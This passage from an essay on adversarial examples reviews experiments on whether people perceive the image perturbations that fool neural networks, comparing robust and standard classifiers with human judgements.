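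This is a good answer to anyone who thinks that robustness is only a human convention, but it has limits. The figure of 68.6% is for random errors, while an adversary who can choose a change of 0.2 brings accuracy down to 2.3%. Whether to prepare for typical disturbances or for the worst one depends on whether anybody has a reason to attack, and the typical size of a disturbance doesn't tell us that.

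Physical measures also can't show that the correct label stays the same after the change, which the definition of a robust feature assumes. That assumption is safe for medical scans, because editing a scan doesn't change whether the patient is ill, but it is less safe for photographs. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) point out in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* that an altered photograph probably no longer shows any real scene, so it is hard to say what it is a picture of. They therefore use the label that people gave the original.

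People may not keep to that label even when changes stay within the usual limits. Many tests allow changes of up to 8/255 in each colour value, assuming that these never alter what people see. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) reports that when changes within this limit fooled one set of networks, they "not infrequently" affected human perception in similar ways. This was an informal observation, but several experiments have studied the question more carefully.

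### A brief look at an altered cat

Elsayed and colleagues added a layer that imitated the blur of the eye to each of ten networks, then designed alterations to pictures to fool all ten at once. They allowed changes of 32 steps on the 0–255 scale, which people can notice but which generally don't change what they call the picture when they have plenty of time. They showed the pictures to 38 people for 63 milliseconds each (71 in some sessions), followed by a rapid series of random patterns, and asked them to choose between two labels, such as "cat" and "dog". As a control, they turned the alteration upside down before adding it to the picture, which kept its size and general look but meant it hardly affected the networks.

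*Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) reports that people's error rate was 4 to 9 percentage points higher with the adversarial pictures than with the controls. In another condition, neither available label was right. For example, people sorting cats from dogs might see an aeroplane altered towards "dog". They chose the target label more than half the time for all three pairs of classes, so the alterations did more than make the pictures harder to recognise.

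Changes this large could also hide parts of a picture that people need. Veerabadran and colleagues, who include most of the original team, repeated the cat and dog test with no time limit. People still made more mistakes with the adversarial pictures (13.5%) than with the controls (8.9%), so hidden details may explain some of the original effect. In *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* (2020), Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers add that the effect on people was small, while networks misclassify such pictures with high confidence.

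### Guessing what a network would answer

In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone (2019) ran eight experiments asking a total of 1,800 people to predict a network's mistakes. Most of the experiments used patterns that a network confidently labels as objects, such as a round golden blob labeled "bagel", rather than photographs with small changes. When people chose between the network's label and a random one, they picked the network's label 74% of the time. When they had 48 labels to choose from, 88% of them agreed with the network more often than chance would predict.

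Dujmović and colleagues found that the second result sounds stronger than it is, because it counts the people who agreed with the network rather than the answers that matched. The average person matched the network on about 10% of the pictures, where chance is 2%, and nobody matched it on as many as half. By the same count, 45% of people guessing at random would have agreed with the network.

They also tested whether people were recognising the objects or guessing from colours and simple shapes. For example, the network labelled a picture containing a bright orange curve "volcano", and the researchers offered "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp" as the alternatives because all of these can include such a curve. People agreed with the network 28.5% of the time when the alternatives were chosen this way (chance is 25%), and 49.8% of the time when they were chosen at random. When the researchers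 made new pictures that looked like television static, people did no better than chance.

Agreement depended so much on the choice of alternatives that guessing probably explains most of it. But we can't learn much about non-robust features from these experiments, because few of the pictures were photographs with faint alterations. Zhou and Firestone themselves doubt that anyone could see a gibbon in the altered panda. They suggest that the limit may be our eyesight rather than our concepts, since some such alterations are too faint even for a monitor to display. Dujmović and colleagues reply that poor eyesight can't be the main difference between people and networks, because networks also fail after changes that people can easily see but ignore, such as a new colour or pose. They are right about networks' errors in general, but eyesight may still explain the panda. If so, we miss the pattern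 because of the limits of our eyes, just as we miss the ultraviolet markings on flowers.

### Choosing between two nearly identical pictures

Veerabadran and colleagues used much smaller changes, of 2 to 16 steps out of 255, and let people look for as long as they liked. In each of three experiments, nearly 400 people saw two altered versions of the same photograph side by side and chose the one that looked more like a particular thing, such as a cat. The photograph might show something different, such as an omelette.

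In one experiment, people saw two versions of a picture, one altered to push a network towards "cat" and the other towards "truck". They were sometimes asked which version looked more like a cat, and sometimes which looked more like a truck. Their choices changed with the question in the direction the researchers expected, so they weren't just picking the clearer picture. In another experiment, the second version had the same alteration as the first, flipped from left to right. Across the three experiments and all sizes of change, people picked the expected version about 53% to 57% of the time.

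The effect persisted at 2 steps but was tiny. In the experiment with two questions, people made the expected choice 52% of the time, while a network that the researchers hadn't used to make the alterations did so 85.3% of the time. People would score 52% if they responded to the alteration on 4% of trials and guessed on the rest. By the same calculation, the network responded to it on about 71% of trials.

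Veerabadran and colleagues conclude that people and networks are both sensitive to subtle statistical patterns in natural images. They tested convolutional networks and networks with a different design, and image alterations made using either kind influenced people's judgments. When people had to choose between the two, they preferred the alterations made using the second kind, which tended to follow the edges of objects.

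The experiments don't establish that people respond to these patterns without being aware of them, because someone who sees two pictures side by side for as long as they like may notice a slight difference and use it. A researcher would need to show that the effect persists in people who can't tell which pictures have been altered. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) describes a suitable test of whether people can tell, in which 330 people judged whether pictures contained alterations of 1/255 to 8/255. A researcher could give the same people both this test and the side-by-side comparison.

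### Which features do people respond to?

Another reason not to conclude that people share networks' non-robust features is that a small change can also move a robust feature slightly without reversing it. In the earlier example of dogs and frogs, the adversary could move furriness by 0.1. This wouldn't make anyone call a frog a dog, but it might make one of two otherwise almost identical pictures of a frog look a little more like a dog. People could therefore choose the expected picture using only the features they normally use.

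A comparison between robust and standard networks supports this explanation. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, used both kinds to alter photographs of animals. Each change had a Euclidean length of at most 30. A change of that length, spread evenly, would move each of a picture's 150,528 numbers by about 20 steps out of 255. Two different photographs are typically about 130 apart, and random noise of length 30 hardly affects what people call a picture. The researchers showed people one picture at a time for a fifth of a second and asked them which of nine kinds of animal they saw.

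Image alterations generated using the standard network had almost no effect on people. Those generated using a network trained to resist changes of length 3 made people abandon the original label about 90% of the time. When the researchers targeted a particular animal, people named it 60% of the time, compared with 11% by chance. Longer viewing, up to 0.8 seconds, made little difference. So people respond strongly to features that a robust network uses, and much less, if at all, to whatever else a standard network uses.

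Computer models of the brain show a similar contrast. *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes* (2025) altered pictures by amounts that people in a pilot test could not detect. In models fitted to brain scans, the changes had brain-like effects if the model used a robust network, but not if it used a standard one. Nobody knows how such changes affect a real brain.

The results of Gaziv and colleagues also count against Buckner's inference as he states it. The features that guided people's answers withstand changes of length 3, but changes of length 30 can reverse them. If changes of up to length 30 are allowed, many of the features people rely on are non-robust, even though they are as natural in Quine's sense as any feature could be.

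One could object that these alterations didn't fool anyone, because "dog" may be the correct label for a picture of a cat once enough of a dog's look has been added. Elsayed and colleagues warn that this reply can make people infallible by definition. If an adversarial example must leave human judgement unchanged, none could ever fool a person. They therefore define one as an input designed to cause a mistake, and give the example of deciding whether a number is prime, where the right answer doesn't depend on what people say. Altered photographs of animals have no such independent answer. But whether or not the new answers are mistakes, a change within the chosen limit has reversed the features people used.

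With the smaller limits that researchers normally use, Buckner's conclusion is probably close to the truth for most of the faint patterns in standard networks, because experiments have found that people barely respond to them. That finding doesn't follow from the meaning of "non-robust".

### Robust features that people don't share

In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) tested whether robust networks are a good guide to the features people use. They took four image classifiers trained to resist changes of 4/255 and used an image generator to produce 1,008 pictures on which two of the classifiers confidently disagreed. For instance, one might label a picture "lion" and the other "race car". Sixty people then chose between the two labels.

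Each classifier matched people's answers between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time, while the majority answer of the other people who saw a picture matched a person's choice at least 85% of the time. The four classifier scores had to average about 50%, because the two classifiers always gave opposite answers and people had to pick one of them. Still, none of the four matched people much better than the others. A simulation confirmed that a classifier with human-like categories would have scored above 85%.

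The better evidence comes from 17 other robust classifiers that the researchers hadn't used to make the pictures. On average, they agreed with a person 67.3% of the time, while two people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. Of these classifiers, the ones that resisted attacks better didn't agree with people more often.

The test is severe, because the pictures are unlike ordinary photographs and the researchers chose them to produce disagreement. This also helps explain the result, since robust training controls what a classifier does with photographs and images close to them. On images further from photographs, two robust classifiers can differ from each other and from people, much as a feature can differ from its twin.

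Training on human judgements does bring networks closer to people. Muttenthaler and colleagues adjusted networks in this way and measured how often they matched the majority's choice of the odd one out among pictures. When the pictures came from broadly different categories, the adjustment raised the networks' match rates from 36–57% to 66–69%, above the 62% rate at which people agreed with one another. The adjusted networks also tended to do better on changed data, so resistance to small changes seems to capture only part of what makes people's sense of similarity useful for prediction.
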